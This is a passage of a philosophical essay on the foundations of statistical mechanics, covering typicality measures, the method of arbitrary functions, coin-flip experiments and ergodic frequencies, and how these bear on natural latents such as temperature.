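The Liouville measure is special because, apart from a constant factor, it is the only measure preserved by every possible Hamiltonian, the energy function that determines how a classical system moves. *Gauge symmetry and the arrow of time* (2025) concludes that this is the only defensible reason for choosing it. Frigg replies that each system has only one Hamiltonian, and so does the universe. If that Hamiltonian also preserves some other measure, it is unclear why it should matter that other, merely possible Hamiltonians would not. *Can Bohmian mechanics be considered complete?* (2025) similarly argues that in Bohmian mechanics, a deterministic version of quantum mechanics, nothing forces us to regard the preserved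 measure as the most natural one.

Werndl's own justification starts from the ways people can prepare a system, each of which corresponds to a probability distribution over initial microstates. She assumes that moving a region slightly changes its probability only slightly, because nobody has fine enough control to prepare the system otherwise. She also assumes that every open region has positive probability under at least one of these distributions. A set should then have typicality measure zero exactly when all the distributions give it probability zero. Werndl proves that the Liouville measure meets this condition, and that any other stationary measure that meets it has the same sets of measure zero. She also proves a version with "very small" in place of "zero", in which the measures are interchangeable for practical purposes.

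This does rule out the measure that favors 90% ones. If we read the strings as binary numbers, those with 90% ones have total length zero, so a distribution that responds smoothly to small movements gives them no probability. But which movements count as small depends on the coordinates. We could relabel the numbers between 0 and 1, without changing their order, so that the strings with 90% ones took up the whole interval except for a set of length zero. Position and momentum are reasonable coordinates in a laboratory, because they are what an experimenter changes.

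The argument needs much less than a full probability distribution, but it does need probabilities. Werndl is right that the typicality measure itself is not a probability in the philosophical sense. However, the measure's justification depends on how accurately an experimenter can prepare a gas, and there was no experimenter to prepare the universe.

### Why would a gas go to equilibrium?

Suppose the Liouville measure is the right one. Goldstein writes that entropy tends to rise basically because high-entropy states occupy an enormously greater volume. Frigg objects that a region doesn't attract systems just because it is large. For example, a single trajectory has measure zero, so nearly all microstates lie off it, but a system on that trajectory never leaves it.

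The same thing can happen with equilibrium itself. Molecules that never collide with one another in a perfectly smooth rectangular box keep their speeds, because bouncing off a wall only reverses one component of a molecule's velocity. If they all start at 500 metres per second, they all stay at that speed, although microstates with a Maxwell–Boltzmann spread of speeds fill nearly the whole energy surface. This matters for natural abstractions because every molecule's speed is a conserved quantity, so a complete list of what lasts includes $N$ speeds, not just a handful of numbers. The macrostates are the same sizes as in an ordinary dilute gas, so the difference comes from the dynamics.

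Reversibility causes another problem. If nearly all the microstates of a half-expanded gas lead to higher entropy, then nearly all of them also came from higher entropy, because reversing the velocities swaps future and past. The usual remedy is to count only microstates that came from the low-entropy starting macrostate. For the universe as a whole, this requires the Past Hypothesis.

Frigg (2009) reports in *Typicality and the Approach to Equilibrium in Boltzmannian Statistical Mechanics* that Goldstein and his collaborator Nino Zanghì told him they had never meant to leave out the dynamics. Goldstein's paper does say that the dynamics would have to be "ridiculously special" to keep a gas out of equilibrium. Frigg turns this into an argument by adding a second typicality claim, that the gas has a typical Hamiltonian. The space of Hamiltonians has no natural measure, so he uses a topological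 notion of typicality, in which the negligible sets are called meagre.

The most orderly Hamiltonians are known to be meagre, which helps, but so are the ergodic ones, for which nearly every trajectory spends time in each region in proportion to the region's volume. Frigg therefore has to conjecture that, for typical Hamiltonians of large systems, the chaotic trajectories form a connected web, the web fills most of the energy surface, and the motion on the web is ergodic. Frigg and Werndl (2012) later argued in *Demystifying typicality* that typical Hamiltonians for gases are epsilon-ergodic, meaning ergodic on all but a tiny part of the energy surface.

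This answers the objection, but it uses a different sense of "nearly all", and the two senses can conflict. For example, the infinite bit strings in which the long-run fraction of ones is one half have measure 1 under the fair-coin measure, yet they form a meagre set. One can also use Frigg's earlier point against the repair. The universe has one Hamiltonian, and as far as anyone can tell it is very simple, so it may not be typical of Hamiltonians in general.

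Reichert's approach does not assume ergodicity. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of the energy surface outside equilibrium. The measure is stationary, so the fraction of time spent outside equilibrium, averaged over all initial states, is also $\varepsilon$. At most a fraction $1/k$ of initial states can spend more than $k$ times this average outside equilibrium. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-10^{24}}$ and $k = 1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, the initial states that spend more than a fraction $10^{-10^{23}}$ of their time outside equilibrium make up less than a fraction $10^{-10^{23}}$ of all initial states.

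The result holds even for the molecules that never collide, which shows its limits. The bound allows exceptions with a total size of $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, which is far larger than $\varepsilon$, so every state outside equilibrium could be an exception. The result explains why a gas in equilibrium stays there, but not why a gas released from one corner spreads out.

Lazarovici and Reichert (2014), in *Typicality, Irreversibility and the Status of Macroscopic Laws*, see typicality as continuous with Boltzmann's 1872 derivation of rising entropy from collisions. Lanford's theorem, which Volchan describes, is the clearest example of the two working together. It shows that, for a very dilute gas of hard spheres, nearly all the microstates that match a given initial distribution of positions and velocities go on to follow Boltzmann's equation, which is irreversible. Lanford's original proof covers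 only about a fifth of the average time between a molecule's collisions, but it starts from Newtonian mechanics and has no unproved assumptions.

### Temperature without probabilities

Typicality works very well for redundancy. If a litre of air is divided into 100 chunks of roughly $10^{20}$ molecules each, the average kinetic energy of a chunk's molecules gives its temperature. At a fixed total energy, the microstates in which a given chunk's temperature is off by more than a degree take up a share of phase-space volume as tiny as the corresponding probability under the canonical distribution. The microstates in which any of the 100 chunks is off take up at most 100 times that share. So for each total energy, almost every microstate gives practically the same temperature in every chunk.

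This statement doesn't assign probabilities to the different energies, so it doesn't depend on what anyone knows. The man who set the heater gets no information from the temperature, but he can still agree that all the chunks have the same temperature. The Telephone Theorem's deterministic constraints, which have to hold with probability 1, can be restated as typicality claims in the same way.

However, redundancy alone doesn't single out the temperature, because the answer to "is it above 50°C?" is redundant too. Only the temperature mediates between the chunks, and mediation depends on intermediate probabilities, not just those near 0 or 1.

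Let $A$ be the event that more than half the molecules in one chunk are in its left half, and let $B$ be the same event for another chunk. At a given temperature, each has a probability of about 1/2, so independence requires them to occur together with probability 1/4. We can define a second measure by multiplying the weight of each microstate by 1.5 if both events or neither occur, and by 0.5 if only one occurs. Under this measure, $A$ and $B$ occur together with probability 3/8, and the chunks share 0.19 bits of information even when the temperature is known. But the change multiplies the measure of any set by a factor between 0.5 and 1.5, so the two measures agree on which sets are negligible. Goldstein's rule therefore doesn't distinguish them, although the temperature mediates exactly only under the first.

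### Could typical frequencies supply the missing numbers?

The difference between 1/4 and 3/8 doesn't affect what counts as typical for a single pair of chunks, but it does for many pairs. Suppose there are 1,000 separate pairs, and we reweight each of them as above. In nearly every microstate, the two members match in about 50% of pairs under the original measure and about 75% under the new one. The set of microstates in which at least 65% of the pairs match has size below $10^{-19}$ by the original measure and above $1 - 10^{-10}$ by the new one.

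Volchan cites a result of this kind, Émile Borel's 1909 theorem that in almost every number between 0 and 1, every block of $k$ decimal digits appears with a long-run frequency of $10^{-k}$. Adjacent digits in such a number are statistically independent, and this independence is a property of the number itself. Perhaps mediation could likewise be a claim about frequencies within a typical microstate.

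This works for a simple feature that occurs many times. But mediation is a condition on the complete microstates of the chunks, and a chunk of $10^{20}$ molecules has more than $2^{10^{20}}$ microstates on any fine grid. No gas contains enough pairs of chunks for each combination to occur even once. An alternative is to follow a single pair over time. Werndl proves that if the dynamics is ergodic, her conditions leave only one typicality measure, which also fixes the intermediate values, and nearly every trajectory spends a fraction of its time in each region equal to that region's measure. For $A$ and $B$, these fractions might show up quickly. For complete microstates, the trajectory would have to wind through the whole energy surface, which Goldstein estimates would take at least $10^{10^{20}}$ units of time, whatever the unit.

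The frequencies also depend on the measure that defines which microstates are typical. Nearly all strings have 50% ones under one stationary measure and 90% under another, so frequencies can't justify choosing one measure over the other.

Barrett and colleagues would make typicality a law of nature. Their law requires the initial state of the world to be Martin-Löf random, which means that it passes every statistical test that a computer program could specify. A Martin-Löf random sequence of fair bits has exactly half ones in the long run and passes every such test for independence. The law guarantees this, whereas a theorem that holds with probability 1 still allows the actual world to be an exception. Barrett and colleagues develop the idea for quantum measurements and expect a similar approach to work in classical statistical mechanics. Such a law would bring independence much closer to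 being a fact about one world. But the law still has to specify the measure, and it constrains only infinite sequences. A Martin-Löf random sequence is still Martin-Löf random if you put a trillion ones in front of it, so the law doesn't guarantee the frequencies in any number of measurements that people could make.

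## Can the dynamics make the choice of probabilities irrelevant?

Typicality depends on a choice of measure, but the choice would hardly matter if the motion of the gas turned very different initial distributions into the same predictions. Mathematicians call this idea the method of arbitrary functions, and its standard illustration is a roulette wheel. *On error operators related to the arbitrary functions principle* (2013) traces the idea to Johannes von Kries, who argued in 1886 that a wheel is as likely to stop on one color as on the next if its sectors are narrow enough. Von Kries gave no precise proof, but Henri Poincaré later did. According to *Poincaré's Odds* (2012), Poincaré wanted to show that nobody needs to know the initial distribution, because it drops out of the final result.

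### Why a wheel stops on red half the time

Suppose a wheel has alternating red and black sectors of equal size, and its initial speed alone determines where it stops. A slightly faster spin brings the next sector to the pointer, so the possible speeds divide into strips that alternately produce red and black. Let every strip have width $\delta$, and let $f$ be somebody's probability density over speeds.

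Pair each red strip with the black strip above it. Every speed $x$ in the red strip has a partner $x+\delta$ in the black one, so the probabilities of the two strips differ by

$$\left|\int_{\text{red strip}} \big(f(x)-f(x+\delta)\big)\,dx\right| \;\leq\; \delta V_k,$$

where $V_k$ is the amount by which $f$ rises and falls within the $k$-th pair. All the rises and falls of $f$ together make up its total variation $V$. Myrvold compares this to hiking along the graph of $f$ and adding up every metre of ascent and descent. (The total variation distance between two distributions is a different quantity.) Summing over the pairs shows that P(red) and P(black) differ by at most $V\delta$. Since they add up to 1,

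$$\left|P(\text{red}) - \tfrac12\right| \;\leq\; \frac{V\delta}{2}.$$

A bell curve of spread $\sigma$ has one peak, of height $0.4/\sigma$, so $V = 0.8/\sigma$. If $\sigma = 100\delta$, then P(red) is within 0.004 of one half. Myrvold cites a sharper bound from Engel's 1992 book on the method. It amounts to $V\delta/4$, or 0.002 in this case. No general bound of this form can be smaller. For example, if $f$ is flat over 201 strips that begin and end with red, P(red) is 101/201, which exceeds one half by exactly $V\delta/4$. The bell curve has no sharp edges, and its P(red) differs from one half by less than $10^{-21{,}000}$.

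Two people can therefore disagree completely about how fast the croupier usually spins the wheel and still agree on the probability of red. Strevens, in *Probability Out Of Determinism*, calls such a wheel microconstant because the same proportion of every small range of speeds leads to red, and he calls that proportion the strike ratio. If it were one third, both people would give red a probability of about one third, so the probability comes from the wheel.

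In Myrvold's frictionless version, a wheel with $n$ sectors turns for a time $t$, and the strips have width $2\pi/nt$. As $t$ grows, P(red) approaches one half for every density with finite $V$, which is why people speak of "arbitrary" functions. Strevens doubts that this limit is relevant, because no human croupier can spin a wheel arbitrarily fast. On a real wheel, a trickster with fine enough control could get red 75% of the time. The trickster's density would peak on every red strip, so $V$ would be very large and the bound would not rule out this result.

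### 350,757 coin flips

A tossed coin works in much the same way. Physics Today (2011) describes Joseph Keller's proof that an idealized coin, spinning end over end without air resistance, becomes fair only in the limit of infinite upward speed and spin. In 2007, Persi Diaconis, Susan Holmes and Richard Montgomery extended the analysis to coins that wobble and predicted that a tossed coin lands on the side it started on about 51% of the time.

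It isn't obvious why a wobble should favor the starting side. Eric-Jan Wagenmakers, who helped to test the prediction, admits in Bayesian Spectacles' *Why Fair Coins Tend to Land on the Side They Started* that he didn't understand it for a long time, since a coin can't remember how it started. The explanation is that the direction of the coin's angular momentum stays fixed during the flight. Call the line perpendicular to the coin's faces its axis, and let $\psi$ be the angle between this axis and the angular momentum. The axis circles around the fixed direction, always at the angle $\psi$. If the coin starts flat with heads up, and the axis has gone through an angle $\varphi$ of its circle, heads is up whenever

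$$\cos^2\psi + \sin^2\psi\cos\varphi > 0.$$

Without a wobble, $\psi$ is 90°, the first term is zero, and heads is up for half of each turn. At 80° the first term is 0.03, and heads is up for 51% of each turn. The final value of $\varphi$ depends so sensitively on the spin and the time in the air that it behaves like the position of the wheel, but $\psi$ doesn't change during the flight.

Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2023), in *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started*, reported 350,757 flips of 44 kinds of coin by 48 people. The coins landed on their starting side 178,079 times, or 50.8% of the time (95% credible interval 50.6% to 50.9%). A statistical model that allows for differences between people estimates 51.0%. Heads came up 50.0% of the time, because a bias towards the starting side favors heads and tails equally if the starting side varies.

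This is good evidence for the approach. Someone who knew only that a coin has two sides would wrongly give it a 50% chance of landing with the same side up as it started, whereas the physical model predicted 51% years before anyone had enough data to check.

However, the results for individual people ranged from 48.7% to 60.1%, and Bartoš and colleagues conclude that people differ in the size of their bias. The bias also shrank as they practiced. The flight removes the effect of differences in spin and timing, but differences in wobble still affect the result because $\psi$ stays constant throughout. Differences in the energy of a gas persist for the same reason.

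### From wheels to gases

Repeatedly doubling a number between 0 and 1 and dropping the whole-number part is like a wheel whose strips halve in width at every step. After $n$ doublings, the starting numbers that end up in the upper half of the interval form strips of width $2^{-(n+1)}$, which alternate with strips of numbers that end up in the lower half. The wheel bound therefore applies. If an observer knows the starting number to within a billionth and has a flat density over that range, then after 35 doublings the observer's probability for the upper half is within 0.01 of one half.

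In the 1930s Eberhard Hopf connected such results to a general property called mixing. Let $\mu$ be a measure of total size 1 that the dynamics preserves, and let $T_tA$ be the region that $A$ has moved to by time $t$. The system is mixing if, for all regions $A$ and $B$,

$$\mu(T_tA \cap B) \;\to\; \mu(A)\,\mu(B) \quad\text{as } t\to\infty.$$

So $A$ spreads out, like milk in stirred coffee, until it takes up the same fraction of every region. Now divide the space into regions $A_1,\dots,A_k$, and give them any probabilities $w_1,\dots,w_k$ you like, spread evenly within each region. The probability of finding the system in $B$ at time $t$ is

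$$\sum_i w_i\,\frac{\mu(T_tA_i\cap B)}{\mu(A_i)} \;\to\; \sum_i w_i\,\mu(B) = \mu(B),$$

and the weights have dropped out. Every density is a limit of such step-shaped ones, so the result holds for all densities.

Mixing also helps to choose between stationary measures, which typicality alone couldn't do. Myrvold's *Beyond Chance and Credence* (2021) has a toy example, which Robertson and Franklin's *Objective Credences, Epistemic Chances, and Explanations of Time Asymmetry* (2024) explains in detail. A ball moves back and forth between a parabola and a diagonal line, and each round trip changes its position by a rule like the logistic map. Flat and bell-shaped initial densities both come close to the same U-shaped density after five steps, so nobody has to choose that density in advance. If the hand that places the ball shakes by a nanometre, after 32 steps the ball is more likely to be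 in one zone than in another twice its size.

For a gas, mixing can happen only within a surface of constant energy. Myrvold points out that any probability density that depends only on the energy never changes. Observers who initially disagree about the energy will therefore keep disagreeing about it.

The agreement is also limited to coarse questions. Reversible dynamics keep the total variation distance between two observers' distributions constant, so their disagreement never goes away. If they disagree about whether the gas started in region $A$, they later disagree just as much about whether it is in $T_tA$, but by then $T_tA$ consists of such fine threads that no instrument can check whether the gas is in it. Rigorous results are much harder to get for gases than for wheels. Myrvold considers it plausible, but not proved, that a wide range of initial distributions lead to the Maxwell–Boltzmann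 distribution of speeds at the same rate.

### Where does the initial density come from?

The method needs an initial density that doesn't put all its weight on the actual microstate. Myrvold uses the degrees of belief that a reasonable person with limited information could have. If all such distributions, after evolving under the true dynamics, give a later event a probability within a small tolerance of the same number $\lambda$, then $\lambda$ is the event's "epistemic chance".

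The number $\lambda$ need not be anyone's opinion. If the dynamics are unknown, $\lambda$ may be unknown too, but people can estimate it by experiment. It also differs from the 1/2 that expresses ignorance. Someone who considers every bias of a coin equally likely gives heads a probability of 1/2 but two heads in a row a probability of 1/3, whereas someone who is sure the coin is fair gives two heads in a row a probability of 1/4.

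On this account, the standard equilibrium distribution is only a stand-in for the true distribution, which is extremely complicated. If $N$ molecules have spread from the left half of a box into the whole of it, their microstate must be one of those that evolved from the left half. The equilibrium distribution gives that set a probability of about $2^{-N}$, so it badly misrepresents what we know. But it gives practically the same predictions as the true distribution for every feasible measurement. For this, Myrvold has to assume that once a gas has reached equilibrium, we can't learn anything about its past from any feasible measurement. Conserved quantities are an exception, since we can learn yesterday's energy by measuring it today. The spin echo also shows that "feasible" has to exclude some ingenious experiments.

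Reasonable beliefs need to be smooth at the start, but they don't stay smooth. If you know where a frictionless wheel started but not how fast it is turning, you later become uncertain about its position too, yet each possible speed still corresponds to exactly one position. Reversing the velocities in this distribution gives the beliefs of someone who has no idea where the wheel is but is certain that a particular mark will line up with the pointer at a particular time. Myrvold rules out such beliefs as unreasonable. Robertson and Franklin reply that this assumes, without explaining why, that we have records of the past and not of the future.

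Strevens tries to define the probability of red without referring to anyone's beliefs. He divides the range of speeds into small intervals and counts how many actual spins fall into each. For red to have a probability, the wheel must be microconstant, and in nearly every long series of spins the counts must vary smoothly from one interval to the next. This smoothness must also be robust, meaning that it would hold for nearly any series that people could easily have carried out but didn't. If these conditions are met, the probability of red is its strike ratio. If a trickster operates the wheel, red has no probability of this kind.

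Strevens also shows that dynamics can make outcomes nearly independent even when their initial conditions are far from independent, which is what mediation requires. Suppose the croupier's spin speeds vary from day to day with a spread of $10{,}000\delta$, but each day's second speed differs from the first by an amount drawn from a bell curve of spread $100\delta$. The two speeds then share about 6.6 bits of information. But even given the exact first speed, the probability of red on the second spin is within 0.002 of one half, so the two colors share at most about 0.00001 bits.

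Butterfield (2011), in *Less is Different*, calls the method of arbitrary functions an attractive way to reconcile determinism with probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. De Canson (2022), in *Objectivity and the Method of Arbitrary Functions*, disagrees, because the method is a theorem that turns probabilities of initial speeds into probabilities of colors. The probabilities of colors are therefore the same kind of thing as the probabilities of speeds, whether beliefs or frequencies. De Canson adds that the robustness comes from grouping many initial states together, which is also possible with numbered balls in an urn, where there are no dynamics.

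The first point is correct, and some defenders of the method accept it. Gallow, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Deterministic Chance*, agrees that the method needs probabilities as input and takes them from reasonable initial beliefs. But natural abstractions don't require objective chance, only that a wide range of observers end up with the same summary, and the robustness that de Canson grants is enough for that. The urn differs from a gas because someone has to paint the balls, while a gas's own collisions create the fine strips.

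### Smooth in which coordinates?

The method's most serious difficulty is that a density is smooth only relative to some way of measuring the initial conditions. If we relabel the speeds so that each red strip has length $1.8\delta$ and each black strip $0.2\delta$, a broad, smooth density over the new variable gives red a probability of about 0.9. Converted back to ordinary speeds, that density is nine times as high on each red strip as on the black strips next to it. *Reviving Frequentism* (2021) adds that the choice of density must rest on facts that don't involve probability, since otherwise the method explains probabilities in terms of probabilities.

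The problem is less serious than it looks, because ordinary changes of variable barely affect the probabilities. If you use the square of the speed, for instance, neighboring strips no longer have equal widths. But at speeds around $1{,}000\delta$ their widths differ by only 0.1%, so red still has a probability of almost exactly one half. Strevens acknowledges that microconstancy is relative to a measure. He relies on standard physical quantities such as time and distance, and asks for results that hold under every reasonable choice.

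The strange variable also has to match how the wheel is painted. If somebody swaps the red and black sectors, the same density over speeds gives red a probability of 0.1 instead of 0.9. Nothing connects the croupier's arm to the colors, so it would be an extraordinary coincidence if the speeds favored one of them. In a gas, the initial density would have to match the outcomes of billions of collisions. I find this reply persuasive, but it assumes that things with no physical connection aren't correlated, which is the same kind of assumption about initial conditions as independent noise in a causal graph.

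Assuming that the distribution has a density affects which abstractions exist. In the string of bits from a coin of unknown bias, the bias was a lasting summary. But if we read such strings as numbers between 0 and 1, their distribution has no density, so the method excludes it and would predict that no summary lasts.

### What observers of a gas agree on

For a gas, we can split an observer's distribution into two factors:

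$$P(x) = \int p(E)\,P(x|E)\,dE.$$

The dynamics never change the first factor, $p(E)$. If the gas is mixing, the second factor becomes indistinguishable from uniform over the energy surface under coarse measurements. After a while, anyone who started with a smooth density will expect the readings from two distant chunks to be nearly independent given the energy.

Typicality couldn't supply this half of the definition of a natural latent. One reweighted measure made two events in separate chunks occur together with probability 3/8 instead of 1/4, and typicality couldn't distinguish it from the original. Mixing can distinguish them. The reweighted measure has a density relative to the original, so if you use it as an initial distribution, the probability returns to 1/4.

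The temperature still tells the person who set the heater almost nothing, because the dynamics leave every observer's $p(E)$ as it was.

The agreement about mediation also needs a restriction. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem allows the parts $X_1$ and $X_2$ to be complete microstates, and the microstates of two large parts of a gas can become more dependent as the gas settles down. Suppose $N$ interchangeable molecules expand from the left half of a box to fill it. The entropy of the whole gas stays constant under reversible dynamics. If each half comes to look like equilibrium in full detail, the entropies of the halves add up to $N$ bits more than the entropy of the whole, even for someone who knows the energy. The two halves therefore share $N$ bits, which is more than $10^{22}$ for a litre of air, and mediation fails by that amount, although no gauge would detect the dependence.

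The case for two small chunks is much stronger. Myrvold cites results showing that when a small system is weakly coupled to a much larger environment, most distributions over the whole give the small system an approximately canonical distribution. We can treat the two chunks together as the small system and the rest of the gas as its environment. Since the canonical distribution factorises, the chunks are nearly independent given the temperature, even in full microscopic detail. However, "most" is again relative to some measure, and the classical proof Myrvold cites covers only discrete states.

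### How long does it take?

The limit $t\to\infty$ is as irrelevant to a gas as it is to a hand-spun wheel, because a gas would take an extremely long time to explore its energy surface. Coarse readings settle much sooner. In ordinary air, each molecule collides roughly every $10^{-10}$ seconds. If each collision at least doubles an error, an observer who knows the initial state to 30 more decimal places than other observers can predict better than they can for at most about a hundred collisions, or a hundred-millionth of a second.

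Other differences last longer. In a sealed box of air 10 cm across, pressure differences cross the box at the speed of sound, in about 0.3 milliseconds, but temperature differences take nearly a minute to even out if the air doesn't circulate. During that minute, the energy of each region is almost conserved, so two observers who disagree about where the warm air started will still make different predictions. Myrvold describes this as local equilibrium, in which small regions settle much faster than the whole.

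There is an upper limit too, because no box is perfectly insulated. Once the air has exchanged enough heat with the room, information about its initial energy is lost as well. Robertson and Franklin make a similar point about a cup of coffee, in which the milk mixes long before the liquid evaporates.

Some quantities stay nearly constant for a long time even though no law conserves them. Hydrogen and oxygen can sit together at room temperature for years without reacting, so their amounts are effectively conserved in most experiments, and disagreements about them persist. Wentworth's short list of energy, number of molecules and volume is therefore right for the box of air only from about a minute after the start until the box has exchanged much heat with the room.

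## Can frequencies within one world supply the probabilities?

The dynamics of a gas never change an observer's distribution over its energy, so the probability that a box is at 80°C has to come from somewhere else. It could come from counting. If a warehouse holds 1,000 sealed boxes of air, 500 at 20°C and 500 at 80°C, then half of them are hot, whatever anyone believes. Frequentists hold that probabilities are proportions of this kind. On their view, $P$ could be the actual distribution of properties over many similar parts of one world, such as chunks of gas, successive moments of one system or members of a species. Such proportions can exist even in a deterministic world, because a single history can contain many gases, dice and cats.

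Frequencies within one world suit natural latents well, since the standard examples already consist of repeated parts. If we take two distant chunks from each box in the warehouse and tally the 1,000 pairs, the two temperatures match in every pair and half the pairs are hot, so the chunks share 1 bit. An advantage over probabilities that express ignorance is that the man who set one of the heaters gets the same tally as everyone else, so the temperature is no longer a trivial latent for him.

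But the tally has to include boxes at different temperatures. If all the pairs come from one box at 80°C, the temperature is constant and carries no information, however many chunks the box contains. Similarly, a die's bias is the same for all its rolls, so it carries information only if the tally includes dice with different biases.

### One gas over a long time

A single gas does pass through many microstates, and nineteenth-century physicists hoped to get probabilities from the time it spends in each region. For a gas that starts in microstate $x_0$ and reaches $x(t)$ at time $t$, define

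$$P_{x_0}(A) = \lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{1}{T}\int_0^T 1_A(x(t))\,dt,$$

where $1_A$ is 1 when the gas is in region $A$ and 0 otherwise. The original hope was that a gas would eventually pass through every microstate with its energy. That is impossible, because a trajectory is a one-dimensional curve and can't fill a surface with more dimensions.

In 1931 George Birkhoff proved the ergodic theorem, which took the place of this false hope. Suppose the dynamics preserves a measure $\mu$ of total size 1. Then for any quantity $f$ with a finite average under $\mu$, the long-run time average of $f$ exists for all initial microstates except a set of $\mu$-measure zero. If the system is also ergodic, meaning that every region the dynamics carries onto itself has measure 0 or 1, the time average equals $\int f\,d\mu$, again except on a set of measure zero. Setting $f = 1_A$ gives $P_{x_0}(A) = \mu(A)$,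 so nearly all initial microstates lead to the same probabilities.

The exceptions have measure zero only according to $\mu$. For example, the molecules of a gas could all bounce back and forth along parallel lines and never meet. Such microstates have Liouville measure zero, but a real gas could still be in one of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ergodic Hierarchy* (2011), whether it is in one is a factual question that no appeal to measures can settle. Using Birkhoff's theorem to justify the Liouville measure would be circular, because dismissing the exceptions already relies on that measure.

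However, a frequentist doesn't have to justify any measure in advance. If the time averages of the actual history converge, they define a distribution, and so determine which stationary measure to use, which typicality couldn't do. Under the distribution defined by the string that repeats every 15 bits, no information is lost, which is the right answer for that string.

van Lith (2001), in *Ergodic Theory, Interpretations of Probability and the Foundations of Statistical Mechanics*, raises further problems for treating time averages as probabilities. Ergodicity does not make successive moments independent. For example, if a wheel advances by the same irrational fraction of a turn at every step, it spends equal time in equal sectors, yet its present position fixes all its later ones. Only the most random class of systems, called Bernoulli systems, behaves like a series of independent trials.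 Richard von Mises, who founded the modern frequency theory, denied that the history of a single system could supply probabilities at all.

Physicists used to argue that a measurement takes so long, compared with molecular motion, that an instrument in effect measures an infinite time average. Van Lith points out that if this were so, no instrument could ever register a change, because the infinite average is the same whenever you start measuring. Real measurements can also be far too short to catch rare events. A gas of 100 molecules has all of them in the left half of its box for a fraction $2^{-100}$ of the time. If the molecules rearrange themselves every millisecond, you would wait about $4\times10^{19}$ years to see this once, roughly three billion times the age of the universe.

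An isolated gas's energy never changes, so its time averages can supply the probabilities of microstates given that energy, but not the probabilities of different energies. Wentworth and Lorell give an example that needs both. If part of a system's state is conserved over a long period and the rest gets thoroughly scrambled, the conserved part should be an approximate natural latent between the system's initial and final states. But within a single history the conserved part never varies, so it carries zero bits of information.

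### Gases that are almost ergodic

John Earman and Miklós Rédei argued in 1996 that ergodic theory doesn't explain why statistical mechanics works. Statistical mechanics also works for systems that aren't ergodic, so something else must explain its success in those systems, and that explanation would presumably cover ergodic systems too. They also doubted that realistic gases are ergodic, because of the Kolmogorov-Arnold-Moser theorem. If you disturb a perfectly orderly system slightly enough, most of its orderly trajectories survive, and a system on one of them never reaches the rest of its energy surface.

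Frigg and Werndl (2011), in *Explaining Thermodynamic-Like Behaviour In Terms of Epsilon-Ergodicity*, reply that the theorem covers only extremely small disturbances. They quote Ian Percival's comparison that, for systems with two degrees of freedom, one version of the proof requires a disturbance smaller than the gravitational effect of a moving bacterium in Australia on a football in Spain. The permitted disturbance shrinks rapidly as the number of particles grows, but real molecules repel each other strongly at close range.

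Their alternative is the epsilon-ergodicity described earlier, in which the non-ergodic region has some very small measure $\varepsilon$. The evidence is good for gases. Nándor Simányi has proved that hard spheres are ergodic in a model where a ball that leaves through one side of the box re-enters through the opposite side. Simulations with more realistic forces show a threshold energy above which the motion appears epsilon-ergodic, and the energies below it are so low that classical physics no longer applies. Epsilon-ergodicity doesn't determine how quickly a gas reaches equilibrium, but simulated gases do so in under $10^{-8}$ seconds. Frigg and Werndl don't extend the claim to solids, where atoms oscillate around fixed positions.

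This largely answers the charge that ergodicity is irrelevant to gases. In their other argument, Earman and Rédei assume that a single property explains thermodynamic behaviour in every system, but gases and solids may need different explanations. But the reply still depends on a choice of measure, since $\varepsilon$ is small by the Liouville measure.

Reichert argues, without assuming ergodicity, that nearly all initial states spend nearly all their time in equilibrium. *Essentially Ergodic Behaviour* (2020) adds the converse, that a region where almost all trajectories spend almost all their time must have overwhelming measure. This is enough to identify equilibrium, but like typicality, it does not settle whether mediation holds.

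### Many places at once

Counting over space is much faster than waiting, because a litre of air already contains about $10^{16}$ pairs of chunks with a million molecules in each chunk.

For such a count to be a good guide to other places, distant regions have to be nearly uncorrelated. Suppose you record a quantity with variance $\sigma^2$ in $N$ chunks, and every two chunks have correlation $\rho$. The variance of the average is then

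$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N} + \Big(1-\frac{1}{N}\Big)\rho\,\sigma^2.$$

If every pair of chunks has correlation $\rho = 0.01$, an average over even $10^{16}$ chunks is no more reliable than an average over 100 independent ones. The usual way to avoid this is to assume that correlations fall off with distance, so that most pairs have a $\rho$ very close to zero.

Correlation is a probabilistic notion, so this looks circular. A frequentist can avoid the circle by counting pairs of regions at each separation. In a crystal, one atom's position is a good guide to the position of another a thousand atoms away, but in a gas it isn't. Wentworth and Lorell expect distant chunks to be independent given the temperature "due to chaos", and counting could test this. It could also test whether things with no physical connection are uncorrelated, which had to be assumed in the method of arbitrary functions. However,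 the test covers only the regions counted and the properties recorded.

### What a hundred thousand samples can show

Finite counts almost never come out exactly independent. Suppose $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent and have $K$ possible values each. Draw $N$ pairs, write $\hat p$ for the observed frequencies, and let $d_{ij} = \hat p_{ij} - \hat p_i\hat p_j$ be the amount by which the frequency of the pair $(i,j)$ misses the product. If the misses are small compared with the products, expanding the logarithm in the formula for mutual information gives

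$$\hat I \approx \frac{1}{2\ln 2}\sum_{i,j}\frac{d_{ij}^2}{\hat p_i\,\hat p_j}.$$

On average $d_{ij}^2$ is about $p_i(1-p_i)\,p_j(1-p_j)/N$. The average of the whole sum is therefore

$$\frac{1}{2N\ln 2}\sum_i(1-p_i)\sum_j(1-p_j) = \frac{(K-1)^2}{2N\ln 2}.$$

With 100 values per variable and 100,000 samples, this is $99\times99/(200{,}000\ln 2)$, or about 0.07 bits, although the true mutual information is zero. Reducing it to 0.001 bits would take about seven million samples.

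If $P$ is just the observed frequencies, the two variables share the 0.07 bits, and any claim that they are independent is slightly false. A statistician would call the 0.07 bits sampling error and subtract it, but that assumes there are true probabilities behind the counts.

An error of 0.07 bits is tolerable for many purposes, but tallying complete microstates gives an absurd result. A chunk of a million molecules has far more than $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ microstates on any fine grid, so no microstate would occur twice in a tally of a million pairs of chunks. Each chunk's microstate would then identify its partner's, and the tally would show $\log_2 1{,}000{,}000 \approx 20$ bits of mutual information. Worse, the pair's serial number would be an exact natural latent. Either chunk determines the serial number, and given that number both microstates are constants and therefore independent. The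 temperature would leave nearly all of those 20 bits unexplained.

So frequencies can support the theorems only for variables that are already coarse. By the formula above, $10^{16}$ pairs of chunks keep the error to 0.07 bits only if each variable has at most about 30 million values, or 25 bits. Somebody has to choose those 25 bits from a microstate of more than a million bits before there are frequencies for the theorems to apply to.

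### Frequencies in nearly every world

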